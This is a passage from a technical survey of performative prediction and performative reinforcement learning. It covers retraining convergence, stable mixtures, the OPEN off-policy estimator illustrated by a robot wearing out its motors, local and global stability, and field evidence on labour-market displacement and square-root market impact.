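Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2, because of the loss's curvature. Switching to the data that the optimal model produces can lower the optimal model's loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, this reduction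 must be at least as large as the extra loss. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

When ε is small, a developer who keeps retraining therefore ends up close to the best available model. For the college, L is 1, and the retrained model can be at most 0.25 from the best one. The actual distance is 0.133.

With a larger ε, retraining can converge and still lead to a bad result. Suppose full-time and part-time students would be equally likely to pass if predictions had no influence (μ = 0), but predictions affect them strongly (ε = 0.8). Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model by a fifth. The stable model (θ = 0) gives everyone a 50 percent chance of passing and has a performative risk of 0.25, the highest of any model the college could use. If the college instead told all full-time students they were certain to pass and all part-time students they were certain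 to fail, 90 percent and 10 percent would pass, and the risk would be only 0.1. The formula's limit of 0.8 on the distance doesn't help the college, because every possible model is within 0.5 of the stable one.

The stable model is clearly fairer to the students, though, because the optimal one creates an 80-point difference between groups that would otherwise do equally well. A model with low performative risk predicts its own consequences accurately, but those consequences can still be undesirable.

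### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on data from a Kaggle credit-scoring competition. They used records of 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted on a loan. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimated each person's risk of default from ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of these: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans.

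As in the strategic scoring example, applicants changed each feature in proportion to its weight. The sensitivity ε determined how much they changed the features, and their chance of repaying stayed the same. After each response, the lender fitted a new model to the altered features.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was low enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence, but retraining also converged at some higher values. Updating the model by one small step per deployment, instead of refitting it completely, also converged at small values of ε, even though none of them met the condition for that method. Retraining may therefore work even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

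In a version with only two features, the researchers could map the performative risk of every model. With a small ε, retraining stopped close to the optimal model, and with a large ε it swung back and forth. The features were real but the applicants' responses were simulated, so the results illustrate the theorem without showing how sensitive actual borrowers are.

### Stable mixtures

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that almost as soon as εβ/γ exceeds the threshold of 1, finding a stable model becomes very hard by any method, not just by simple retraining. The problem is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists doubt that an efficient method for that exists. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

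The result concerns the worst case with many parameters. With a single parameter and a known response, such as 1 + 2θ, one line of algebra gives the stable model.

A developer can avoid the problem by using more than one model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a mixture is a collection of models, one of which is drawn at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Stable mixtures exist however people respond, even if the distribution map jumps. Jumps are likely because schools and hospitals often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. If a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60 percent, a tiny change in the model can decide whether a student gets help.

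Farina and Perdomo show that developers can build an approximately stable mixture by running a common type of learning algorithm, called "no-regret", and keeping every model it deploys. Over time, a no-regret algorithm's average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive.

Retraining on the whole history instead of the latest day is enough to make the bridge forecasts converge. They then run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one-half. The bridge still jams on about half of all days, but the average loss falls toward 0.25.

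This approach may require many deployments, because making the mixture ten times closer to stable takes roughly 10 to 100 times as many, depending on the loss. Deployments can be scarcer than data. For example, a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs only a fixed number of additional deployments for each tenfold improvement. That number grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits small models better than large ones. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can also average the parameters across the resulting mixture to get a single stable model.

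Stability has the same weakness for mixtures as for single models. It compares the mixture with alternatives on data that the mixture produced, so it involves only the alternatives' decoupled risk. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can have the highest performative risk of all, as in the college example with μ = 0.

### Searching for an optimal model

To find a model with a lower performative risk, a developer has to learn how the data respond to the model. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* by deploying slightly different models and comparing the results. They use pricing as an example. Suppose a shop earns a margin of θ dollars on each item and sells 100 − 10θ items a day. At a margin of $3, it sells 70 items and earns $210 a day.

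A small increase in the margin has two effects. With sales fixed, it would add profit at a rate of $70 a day per dollar of margin. But it would also lose the shop sales at a rate of ten per dollar, each worth $3, so the net gain is $40 per dollar. The shop should keep raising its margin until the two effects cancel at $5, where it makes 50 sales and a profit of $250. An analyst who treated the logged sales as fixed would see only the gain and recommend the highest margin allowed, even though the shop would sell nothing at $10.

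The shop can estimate how much a higher margin reduces sales by trying margins of $2.90 and $3.10. If it sells an average of 71 items at the lower margin and 69 at the higher one, sales fall by ten items for each extra dollar. The algorithm uses this estimate to take a step toward a better margin, then repeats the test at the new margin.

The main version of the method tests a small increase and a small decrease in every parameter, so a shop with 50 products would need 101 deployments for each step. The developer also has to know what kind of distribution the data follow, such as Poisson for daily sales. The search is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes no longer help. A much better model may exist elsewhere, because performative risk can have several low points even when the ordinary loss has only one.

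How much a developer can do without such tests depends on what she knows about the distribution map. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues classify methods this way in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). A developer who can simulate people's responses accurately can try thousands of models without deploying any. One who knows only the general form of the response can estimate its details from data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when data are scarce, this can work better than a method with fewer assumptions, even if the assumed form is somewhat wrong. But collecting more data does not reduce the error that comes from assuming the wrong form.

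### Memory and outside change

The basic framework assumes that a model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer deploys it or which models came before it. But a person's taste in music may depend on years of recommendations. In a version that Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj proposed in 2022, the data move only part of the way toward their new distribution in each period. If they move a fifth of the remaining distance each week, they have covered only 67 percent of it after five weeks. A developer who retrains after one week is then fitting data that mostly reflect the old model. Farina and Perdomo's result for no-regret algorithms also holds when the data depend on the whole history of models, but it then covers only the sequence of models the developer actually deployed.

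The framework also leaves out passive change, which happens regardless of the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture. A share 1 − α responds to the model, and the remaining share α comes from a distribution that the model does not affect but that can change over time. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.5, the original theorem offers no guarantee, but if half the data do not respond to the model, the factor falls to 0.75 and each round brings the model closer to the current stable model.

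The unresponsive share helps only if it changes slowly. When it changes, the stable model changes too, so a developer who retrains on the latest data is always somewhat behind. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra loss from this delay grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining may therefore work well when a population ages slowly but badly when demand swings suddenly.

### Several models at once

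In many markets, several organizations' models affect the same people. Drivers in one city may follow different navigation services, each of which retrains on traffic that the others helped create. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) represents this by giving each pair of organizations a number that measures how much one organization's model disturbs the fitting of the other's.

Such effects can prevent convergence even if each organization would reach a stable model alone. Suppose two services each have one parameter, and the best fit for each is 1 + 0.6 × its own parameter + 0.6 × its rival's. If the rival's parameter stays fixed, each round of retraining cuts a service's distance from its stable value by 40 percent. If both start from the same value and retrain together, each round moves them 20 percent further from the only stable pair. Neither service could detect this by testing its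 own model while its rival's stayed fixed.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if every organization uses a no-regret algorithm, their models over time form a stable mixture, regardless of how many organizations there are or how strongly they affect each other. In such a mixture, no organization could have reduced its average loss on the resulting data by switching to a single fixed model. The result does not rule out large swings along the way.

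A model may also affect the people in its training data differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that learns from its existing users to predict the behavior of potential ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look reliable for the users the developer can check but fail for everyone else. The paper proves limits on how large the resulting error can be. It also finds that the more a model changes people's behavior, the less its data can show about how it will perform on others.

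## Sequential policies that change their environment

The effects of a model's past actions remain after a developer replaces the model. A policy that acts repeatedly therefore operates under conditions that its own earlier actions helped create, and its log covers only those conditions.

Besides active and passive non-stationarity, Chandak and colleagues define hybrid non-stationarity, in which a policy's actions and outside forces both change the environment. Public health is an example, because hospitals and equipment also change for reasons unrelated to past treatments.

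Passive change is easier to forecast, because it would happen under any policy and often follows the calendar. Shimizu and colleagues give extra weight to records that share a calendar feature with the target date. To predict results for a Saturday from a log that covers all days of the week equally, their estimator counts each Saturday record seven times and uses the other days only to fit a model that adjusts for remaining differences. In tests on synthetic and real recommendation data, the estimator was substantially more accurate than earlier methods. It would not help with changes that the new policy causes, such as wear on a robot's motors, because past records only show the wear under the old policy.

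### A robot that wears out its motors

Chandak and colleagues illustrate active change with a robot that does one task a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, because running finishes the task sooner. But running wears the motors, which lowers what the robot earns on every later day, whether it walks or runs. Suppose that each run lowers later earnings by 5 percent. Starting with new motors, 20 days of running earn

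10 + 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.95² + … + 10 × 0.95¹⁹ = 10 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 128

while 20 days of walking earn 160.

Now suppose an analyst has a 20-day log from a robot that ran with probability 0.1 each day and otherwise walked. It ran twice, earning 10 the first time and 9.5 the second. If the analyst uses importance sampling to evaluate a policy of always running, each run gets a weight of 10 and each walk a weight of zero. The estimate is (100 + 95)/20 = 9.75 a day, or 195 over 20 days.

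| Days | Walking every day | Running every day, forecast from the log | Running every day, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 48.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 80 | 97.5 | 80.3 |
| 20 | 160 | 195 | 128.3 |
| 40 | 320 | 390 | 174.3 |

The response gap grows from about −4 after five days to −67 after 20 and −216 after 40. Running is still slightly ahead after ten days, so even a live trial of that length would favor the worse policy.

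Re-estimating the rewards every day would not solve the problem, because running earns 25 percent more than walking on the same day, however worn the motors are. Chandak and colleagues point out that a method designed for passive change would detect the decline, model it as the result of outside causes and keep selecting running, which makes the damage worse.

Running is sometimes the better choice. With new motors, a run earns 2 more than walking that day but reduces everything the robot earns later by 5 percent, so it is worthwhile when the robot has less than 40 left to earn. The best plan for 20 days is to walk for the first 15 and run for the last five, which earns about 165. To find such a plan, the analyst has to know how each action affects later days as well as what it earns immediately.

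### Why one long log is hard to reweight

Most methods for evaluating sequential policies assume either that the analyst can observe many separate runs from the same starting point or that the environment has settled into a steady state. Neither assumption holds for the robot, whose motors only get worse, or for public health, since a country has a single medical history and can't return to 1990 to try another treatment policy.

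Treating the robot's whole history as one long episode does not help, because the weights multiply across days as they did across rental listings. Twenty runs in a row would have a weight of 10²⁰ and would never appear in a real log. The analyst needs an assumption that lets her learn from shorter stretches.

### The OPEN estimator

Chandak and colleagues propose such a method, called OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains). It divides the log into episodes, such as days, and uses importance weights twice.

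The first use is the ordinary one. Let Gᵢ be the reward in episode i, and let ρᵢ be the episode's importance weight, which multiplies together the ratios for all the actions in it. Then

Ĵᵢ = ρᵢ × Gᵢ

estimates what the new policy would have earned in episode i, given the conditions at its start. The old policy's actions in earlier episodes produced those conditions, so a trend in these estimates shows how the new policy's performance would change while the old policy was in charge.

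For the robot, the difference is large. If the motors are new on Monday and the old policy chooses Monday's action, a run on Tuesday earns on average 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.95. An analyst who assumed this 0.5 percent daily decline continued would forecast about 191 for 20 days of running, starting with new motors, which is barely better than the forecast that ignored wear.

OPEN corrects this by reweighting the earlier episode too:

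ρᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁ = ρᵢ × ρᵢ₊₁ × Gᵢ₊₁

This estimates what the new policy would earn in the next episode if it had also acted in the current one. In the example, the extra weight removes every Monday on which the robot walked and multiplies the others by 10. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10 × 9.5 = 9.5, which now shows the full decline of 5 percent.

Next, OPEN estimates a rule for predicting each episode's performance from the one before. In the simplest case, performance in the next episode is a fixed multiple of performance in the current one, which for a running robot is 0.95. An ordinary regression tends to get this number wrong because the analyst has only noisy estimates of current performance. When the noise in those estimates is unrelated to the noise in the outcomes they predict, Chandak and colleagues show that

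fitted multiple = true multiple × S / (S + N)

where S is the average squared performance and N is the average squared noise. If the two are equal, the regression returns 0.475 instead of 0.95, and the robot appears to lose half its earning power every day. A longer log does not remove this bias.

To correct the error, OPEN uses an instrument, a variable that is related to the true input but not to its noise. The estimate from the previous episode can serve this purpose, since performance in neighboring episodes is usually related, while Chandak and colleagues prove that the earlier estimate is uncorrelated with the current estimate's error. The fitted multiple becomes

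Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ × ρᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ × Ĵᵢ

For three days that start with new motors, the expected values of the numerator and denominator are 90.25 and 95, and their ratio is 0.95, the correct value. The last step is to apply the rule repeatedly. Starting from 10, this gives 9.5, then 9.03, and so on, for a total of about 128 over 20 days.

The second weight increases random error. In the robot's log, only one in a hundred pairs of neighboring days consists of two runs, and each such pair gets a weight of 100. The version that Chandak and colleagues tested reduces this error by weighting the regression's squared errors instead of the outcomes. It also predicts each episode from the previous 400 instead of one.

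### When the way the world changes is itself fixed

OPEN allows the environment to change but assumes that the way it changes stays the same. For the robot, a run must cause the same proportional wear next month as it did last month. OPEN also assumes that a policy's past performance contains enough information to predict how its performance will change. The robot meets this condition because the wear on its motors can be inferred from its earnings.

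Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails. An industrial motor may deteriorate with no effect on its output until the day it breaks, so its past performance is flat and gives no warning of the breakdown. A method can still learn sudden changes if they recur in a regular pattern. It can also learn cycles if the analyst uses enough past values. For example, if performance rises and falls regularly, the analyst needs the last two levels to tell which way it is moving.

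A forecast can also fail even though the assumption holds. Suppose motors wear much faster once they have lost half their power. The rule never changes, but the motors of a robot that mostly walks will not lose that much power while data is being logged, so a line fitted to its records will not show the acceleration. The further the new policy moves the environment beyond the conditions the old policy produced, the more the forecast depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

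### Four simulated tests

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations. In each, they ran an old policy for 2,000 episodes and forecast how a new policy would perform over the next 200. To check the forecast, they copied the simulated environment as the old policy had left it and ran the new policy in 30 possible futures, which nobody could do with a real patient or vehicle.

| Simulated task | What changed | Type of change |
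|---|---|---|
| Robot that walks or runs | Running wore the motors | Active |
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | The engine lost force in proportion to the car's average speed | Active |
| Insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes | The patient's body moved back and forth between two known conditions | Passive |
| Dispatch of four air ambulances across 34 zones | Urgent calls rose and fell, and ambulances became slower with use | Hybrid |

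The researchers compared OPEN with two other methods. One was a standard importance sampling method, which ignores change. The other was Pro-WLS, an earlier method that fits a curve to past performance and treats all change as passive. The standard method's bias grew as the environment changed faster. Pro-WLS followed the changes better but was still less accurate than OPEN. In the robot simulation, where the robot mostly walked under the old policy and mostly ran under the new one, OPEN correctly forecast that performance would fall faster after the switch than it had in the log.

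OPEN also beat Pro-WLS on the diabetes task, although that task had no active change. The second weight can't explain this advantage, because it is unnecessary when actions do not affect later conditions. Chandak and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the two methods extend a trend into the future, since Pro-WLS is more sensitive to the choice of curve. Some of OPEN's advantage on the other tasks may have the same cause. When the environment did not change, the standard method, which does not allow for change, was the most accurate in the tests designed for passive change.

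These tests favor OPEN in one respect, because the researchers programmed the wear to be gradual and regular. The diabetes simulator is a harder test of the assumption, since its equations do not make a policy's performance follow any simple trend. OPEN also gives a single figure with no margin of error, and its estimates varied widely when change was fast. Chandak and colleagues warn that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible".

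### Performative reinforcement learning

Forecasting how one policy will perform is easier than choosing the best among many. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains policies for repeated decisions. It usually represents the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so later rewards count for less.

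Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the rewards and transition probabilities as fixed. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both depend on the deployed policy. They write M(π) for the environment that results from deploying π. A self-driving car, for instance, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so its designers can't describe the traffic it will meet without knowing how it drives. If V(π; M) is the value of policy π in environment M, then

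V_log(π) = V(π; M(π0))

V_dep(π) = V(π; M(π))

The concepts of stability and optimality from performative prediction also apply here. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest value when deployed.

Mandal and colleagues show how these can differ with an example that has two actions and a single state. Imagine a radio station that plays new songs a share θ of the time and old favorites otherwise. Listeners' average enjoyment is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a new song and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a favorite, because new songs grow tiresome when the station plays many of them, while favorites become more welcome. Overall enjoyment is

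θ(0.5 − 0.2θ) + (1 − θ)(0.5 + 0.2θ) = 0.5 + 0.2θ − 0.4θ²

Average enjoyment is highest at θ = 0.25, where it equals 0.525. At that point, favorites score 0.55 and new songs 0.45, so a station that retrained on its records would drop new songs altogether. Without that variety, the score for favorites would fall to 0.5. New songs would also score 0.5, so the policy would be stable because retraining would give the station no reason to change it.

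In M(π), the environment depends on the current policy but not on earlier ones, so the model does not describe the robot's motors unless the state includes their wear. A 2024 extension by Ben Rank and colleagues lets the environment adjust gradually over several deployments, but most results in the field assume that the environment responds fully to each deployment.

### When retraining converges

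The radio station shows why retraining can be unstable. A tiny difference in enjoyment is enough to make it switch from playing only new songs to playing only favorites. To prevent such jumps, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the total reward:

(λ/2) × Σ d(s,a)²

Here d(s,a) measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its visits over many states and actions, so with the penalty, a small change in rewards causes only a small change in the best policy.

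They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transition probabilities respond to a change in the policy. This resembles the condition for retraining a predictive model, with the penalty supplying the curvature that the loss supplied there.

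The condition is very demanding. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ has to exceed about 2 million. If no single reward is above 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The retrained policy would then converge mainly because rewards had almost no effect on it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty. Mandal and colleagues examined this in a simulated grid world, where one agent retrained repeatedly and another adjusted smoothly to it.

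If the learner has only records of the deployed policy's actions, the proof also requires overlap. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the results to environments with too many states to list, such as most recommendation systems. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on a limited number of known features, so the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But the extension also requires a direct limit on how strongly the transition probabilities respond to the policy, and a larger penalty can't replace that limit.

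### Searching for the best policy

Until recently, this research aimed only at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first method proved to find a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. The learner tests pairs of small, opposite changes to the policy, as the shop did with slightly higher and lower margins, but in many random directions. It measures each test policy in the environment which that policy produces.

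The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state reasonably often. It also requires a bonus for choosing actions at random that is large compared with the environment's response. Under these conditions, any policy that no small change can improve is close to the best policy overall, so the search can't get stuck on a poor one.

Chen and Huang compared their method with retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions. The reward for an action was the probability that the policy would choose it. Retraining began with a policy that chose each action a quarter of the time. Under that policy every action earned 0.25, so none looked better than the others and retraining never changed the policy. A policy that always chose the same action would have earned 1 per step, but this could not be learned from the starting policy's records. Their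 method moved away from the starting policy and reached policies with higher value when deployed.

The simulation's rewards respond to the policy far more strongly than the theorem allows, so its results do not confirm the theorem. They do show that the search can succeed outside the proven conditions, at least in one small example. The search ran for 401 rounds with 1,000 pairs of test policies in each, or 802,000 evaluations. That took under two hours on a laptop, but an organization that had to deploy each policy for a day would need about 2,200 years. The proof requires roughly 10,000 times as many evaluations to make the error ten times smaller.

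A better estimate of the direction of improvement might reduce this burden. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for how a policy's deployed value changes as its parameters change, and build a learning algorithm on it. Their formula adds the effect of changing the environment to the ordinary formula, which covers only the effect of choosing different actions in a fixed environment.

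### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo showed that a stable mixture of predictive models exists however people respond. This raised the hope that stable sequential policies also exist without limits on how strongly the environment reacts to the policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that whether they do depends on how stability is defined.

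A mixture of policies is locally stable if changing the choice of action in any one state would not help on average, given how often the deployed policies reach that state and what they do afterward. It is globally stable if no other policy would have done better in the environments that the mixture produced. The two conditions are equivalent when there is only one decision, but they can differ over a sequence of decisions because another policy may reach states that the deployed policies rarely reach.

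Mandal's main example, generated by the AI model Fable 5, can be retold as a story about a convoy that has to cross ten valleys, each by a north road or a south road. Bandits watch either all the north roads or all the south roads, and stop half the convoys that use a watched road. They know the convoy's policy but not its choices on the day, and they watch whichever side makes the convoy less likely to get through.

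The convoy can then get through at most 5.6 percent of the time under any policy. This is 0.75¹⁰, the success rate of choosing a road by coin flip in each valley. Suppose that the convoy draws one of two policies before each trip, one that very slightly favors the north roads and one that very slightly favors the south roads. The bandits watch the north roads on half of the trips and the south roads on the rest. Neither road is better on average in any single valley, so the mixture is locally stable, or can be made as close to locally stable as the convoy likes.

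But a convoy that always went north would get through on every trip when the bandits watched the south, and on 0.1 percent of the others. That convoy's average success rate in these environments is just over 50 percent, so the mixture is far from globally stable. No other mixture comes closer. Whichever side the bandits watch, the success rates of "always north" and "always south" average just over 50 percent, so at least one of them beats any mixture by a wide margin.

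The convoy would be wrong to adopt "always north" because of this comparison, since the bandits would then watch the north roads and let through only one convoy in a thousand. The 50 percent is the policy's value in the logged environment, and the 0.1 percent is its value once deployed. A test of global stability compares policies in environments that other policies produced, so a policy can fail it even when no better policy is available.

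Mandal proves that a simple learning rule makes a mixture approximately locally stable in any environment, even one that responds with sudden jumps. After each deployment, the rule raises the probability of actions that did well, with larger changes in states the policy visited more often. Making the mixture ten times closer to stable takes about 100 times as many deployments.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay close to some fixed reference, though they may jump within that range and the rewards may respond in any way. The remaining error is then at most about γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where ε_P measures the width of the range. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an ε_P of 0.01, which means that no policy shifts more than half a percent of the probability, this upper bound is 9, and the highest possible value is 10. The guarantee is therefore weak even when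 the policy barely affects the transitions. The true error may be much smaller. Mandal's lower bound for learners with restricted data is only about 0.011 in this case, and closing the gap between the two bounds remains an open problem.

Several learners can share an environment that responds to all of them. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study games where a single function tracks how each player's gains change. They prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment is not too sensitive to the players' policies, and that players can come close to it by each improving their own policy. Mandal extends the result on local stability to any number of players in any game, but global stability can fail even when the rules never change. If a second player replaces the bandits, that player's choices create the same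 difficulty.

### The missing field measurements

The proofs assume that the environment responds in a certain way, and the simulations use responses that researchers wrote. Mandal's 2026 paper contains no experiments. Chandak and colleagues based their air ambulance simulation on real data, but the wear on the ambulances was their own addition. None of this work estimates ε_r or ε_p for an actual recommender or fleet of vehicles, so nobody can use it to check whether a real system meets the conditions for convergence.

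Measuring how policies change their environments would require running each policy in a comparable environment for long enough that the effects of its past actions build up. A company could do this with two fleets of identical robots, one that mostly walks and one that mostly runs. It would be much harder for a recommender whose users talk to one another, and harder still for a national health policy, which has only one population to act on.

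## Why the effects grow with capability and reach

The response gap may grow as policies become more capable and more widespread, because a strong program with millions of users might disturb its surroundings more than a weak program with a few hundred. Old records would then be a worse guide to how such policies perform. This growth is mathematically possible but not guaranteed, and there is better evidence for an effect of reach than for an effect of capability.

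### A limit on the response gap

V_log averages the new policy's reward over data from D(π0), and V_dep averages it over data from D(π). A limit on the difference follows in three steps:

1. The sensitivity ε, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, caps how far the data move per unit change in the policy. Going from π0 to π therefore moves the average data point by at most ε × distance(π, π0).
2. Let L be the most that the reward can change when a data point moves by one unit. If the average data point moves by m units, the average reward changes by at most L × m.
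3. Together these give |response gap| ≤ L × ε × distance(π, π0).

In the example of the college that tells students their chances of passing, L is 1 and ε is 0.25. The limit is 0.05 for the model with θ = 0.2, whose actual gap was 0.02, and 0.1 for the model with θ = 0.4, whose actual gap was 0.08. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses the same limit to rule out bad models without deploying them. It skips any model that would do worse than one already tried, even with the most favorable response the limit allows.

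Capability and reach don't appear in the formula, so they matter only if they raise one of its three factors. Reach can raise ε, because a policy that covers more people changes more of the data. A capable policy may differ more from past practice, which increases the distance. L is larger where more money or health depends on each decision.

Even then, raising the limit does not necessarily raise the gap. The data may change without affecting the reward. For example, a new home page may lead visitors to switch from phones to laptops but stream just as much music. Two responses may also cancel each other out. The limit is based on the steepest response anywhere in the range of possible policies, but a particular policy may fall where people hardly respond.

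An analyst also cannot determine ε from her logs. Records from two past policies show how much the data changed between those two, but ε has to cover every pair of policies, including ones that nobody has tried. The logs can therefore give a lower bound on ε, but checking that ε is within the limit requires an upper bound.

### How the error grows with the number of users

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a simple model of how reach affects ε. Suppose C firms serve a population and each person picks one at random. When one firm changes its model, only its own users respond, so the population's data change 1/C as much as they would if the firm were a monopoly. For example, if a monopoly lender's new rule would change the average bank balance across all applicants by $500, the same rule at one of ten lenders would change that average by $50.

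But the small lender's own applicants still change their balances by $500 on average, so its forecast is as wrong for each of them as the monopoly's would be. When people respond separately, greater reach increases the total error because more people are affected, but the error per person stays the same.

Crowding differs because each additional user makes the outcome worse for the others. In the two-road example, the delay for each driver on road B rose in proportion to the share of drivers using it, so the total error rose roughly with the square of that share. Researchers have to observe the same policy at different levels of reach to find out which pattern applies in a real market.

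### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) did this for a program that helped unemployed young graduates find work. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who met her about once a week and looked for suitable vacancies. An agency earned its full fee only if the participant found a job lasting at least six months and was still employed six months after starting it.

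The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered the program, either 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They then chose at random which eligible job seekers in each market got an offer. They could therefore compare people who got no offer, but whose competitors did, with similar people in markets where nobody got one.

After eight months, unemployed people who were offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same markets who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in markets without the program. So most of the apparent benefit came from the comparison group doing worse, although the 2.1-point loss was only marginally significant.

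Only about a third of the people offered the program enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who did, 36 found a stable job because of the program, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated people around them missed out on one. A comparison within the treated markets would have given an estimate of 57 jobs gained. These figures are imprecise, and the true net effect could be zero or somewhat positive. Any gains had disappeared after a year. In the published version, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) conclude that the program had very little net benefit.

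Untreated people in the experiment fared about equally well whether the program covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of eligible job seekers, so the experiment did not show that the harm grew with reach. This was a weak test, though, because eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers. Going from 25 to 75 percent coverage raised the share of all young job seekers who were offered the program by only 9.5 percentage points, and the share who enrolled by about three.

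In the quarter of occupations where eligible graduates were most common among job seekers, the program reduced untreated people's chances of getting a fixed-term contract of at least six months by about three times as much as it did overall. But when the researchers also counted permanent jobs, the estimated harm in these occupations was no larger than average.

Displacement also depended on how scarce jobs were. The researchers found it in areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, but no significant displacement elsewhere. Programs with the same reach can therefore have very different effects depending on the job market.

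Earlier studies that Crépon and colleagues review had mixed results too. Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg found that a French training program helped participants less in markets where more people took part, which suggests crowding. But nobody had randomized the number of participants, so those markets may have differed in other ways. A study of a British program for unemployed young people found no significant effect on others in the same areas.

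### Orders that move the market

Financial markets allow much more precise measurements. A fund that wants to buy many shares usually splits the purchase into small orders, and the price tends to rise as they go through. According to the square-root law,

price change / daily volatility = c × √(Q/V)

where Q is the total number of shares the fund buys, V is the number that all traders exchange in a day, and c is usually close to 1. Buying four times as many shares therefore moves the price twice as far.

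In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested the law with records of every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They counted an account's consecutive orders in the same direction as one large order. They estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 if the law holds, separately for each heavily traded stock. A change to the trading system in 2015 split the records into two periods, which gave 2,299 estimates in total.

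The average estimate of the exponent was 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly, so the small difference from 0.5 probably comes from the method. The average across 1,293 active traders was 0.493, though the estimates for individual traders varied more.

Suppose a fund finds a strategy that would have earned 0.30 percent on each purchase at the recorded prices. The stock's daily volatility is 2 percent, and c is 0.842, the Tokyo average. The table assumes that the price follows the same curve while the order is being filled, so the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final price change. It ignores the cost of selling the shares later.

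| Order as a share of daily volume | Final price change | Average extra cost | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.19% |
| 4% | 0.34% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| 16% | 0.67% | 0.45% | −0.15% |

The forecast from the log is 0.30 percent for every order size, because the recorded prices do not reflect the fund's own purchases. The response gap is the negative of the extra cost. The gap per share grows with the size of the order, but less than proportionally. Buying 16 times as many shares makes the gap per share four times as large and the total gap 64 times as large.

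Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root also fit the effect of orders on Apple's share price better than a straight line did over 178 trading days. The Tokyo records are much stronger evidence, because Vasaikar studied only one stock and had to guess which anonymous orders belonged together.

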